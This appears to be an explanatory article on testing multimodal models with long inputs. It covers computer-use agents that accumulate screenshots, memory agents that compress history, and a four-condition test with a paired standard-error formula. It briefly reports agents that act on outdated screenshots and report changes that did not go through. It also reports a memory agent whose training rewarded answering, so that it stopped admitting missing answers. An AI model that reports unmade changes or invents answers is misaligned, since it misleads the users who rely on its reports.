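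The document format is also worth testing. At 128K in MMLONGBENCH, Qwen2.5-VL-32B did far better with extracted text than with page images when the answer was in plain text. When the answer depended on a chart or layout, it scored 34.3 with page images and 19.4 with extracted text. A reviewer can run the model on both formats and read the documents where the answers differ. Matching answers are weaker evidence, since the model can make the same mistake with both formats.

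### Agents that keep screenshots

An agent that operates a computer from screenshots builds its own haystack as it works. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. An agent that took a screenshot every ten seconds for that long and kept them all would have 240. At 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each screenshot would use about 2,450 tokens if the model did not scale it down. Together they would use about 590,000 tokens, almost two thirds of the model's maximum input.

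Most of an agent's screenshots are close copies of one another. If an agent changes the quantity in an order from two to three, many earlier screenshots show a two in the quantity box, and only the latest shows a three. An agent that relies on an old screenshot may "correct" an order that was already right, or report a change that did not go through. A needle test with one conspicuous picture cannot reveal this error because it contains no outdated copies of the needle.

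The closest published evidence comes from MEMLENS questions in which a fact about the user changes four times and only the last version counts. At 128K, GPT-5.4 answered 43.1% of them correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.0%. These questions use conversations rather than screen histories, and a current screenshot at the end of the input is probably easier to identify than the last of four remarks. An agent can reduce the risk of acting on an outdated screenshot by taking a new one before any step that is hard to undo and deleting old ones it no longer needs.

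Replacing old screenshots with written notes saves tokens, but it limits the agent to what the notes record. Ren and colleagues tested seven agents that store a compressed record of the conversation and search it later. Six of them had low accuracy that stayed within 7 points from 32K to 256K. Mem0, which received captions instead of images, answered only 8.2% of the questions about one earlier session at 128K. If a caption leaves out the number in a box, no later search can recover it. Keeping the original image files and storing only the notes in the context would let an agent look at the images again.

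Some memory agents also became less likely to say that the answer was missing. Qwen3-VL-8B declined 81.8% of the unanswerable questions when it read the conversation directly. M2A, an agent built on that model with further training, declined 22.7%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded finding and answering but never rewarded a justified refusal. Longer inputs can have a similar effect without that training. GLM-4.6V, an open model, declined 93.3% of the unanswerable questions at 32K but 30.0% at 128K, whereas GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still declined about 95% or more.

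### What a user should measure

A small test on one's own material is more useful than a published haystack score. A hundred questions with known answers are enough to detect a large loss. They should use the images, resolution and wording of the intended task, and the tester should run them under four conditions:

1. The model gets only the images that the question needs. This clean baseline shows how many errors would remain even with a perfect search.
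2. The same images appear among others from the user's own files, in the usual number and at varied positions.
3. The other images include the most confusable ones available, such as the previous version of a contract or the same form a minute earlier.
4. The needed images are missing, and the correct response is to say so. This condition matters more for large collections, where false reports accumulate.

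Comparing the conditions question by question gives a more precise result than comparing two averages. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right with the needle alone and wrong in the haystack, and c the number for which the reverse is true. With n questions, the loss is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If b is 18 and c is 4 out of 100 questions, the loss is 14 points with a standard error of about 4.5. The loss is very probably real, but it could be 6 points or 22. Detecting a loss of 2 or 3 points requires well over a thousand questions.

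Evaluators should also run each question several times, because a model may give different answers to the same input. If the answers differ between runs, a person should check the question. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since an image may mislead the model every time, so repeated runs cannot replace known answers. Three runs of a hundred questions also should not be counted as three hundred questions.

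Such a test is affordable for many users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens. A hundred photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels use about 137,000 tokens, so each question about them costs about $1.10 in input tokens. Running a hundred questions three times in each of the three full-haystack conditions would cost about $1,000. A user can start with the clean baseline, which costs a few dollars in input tokens, and stop there if the model makes too many mistakes.
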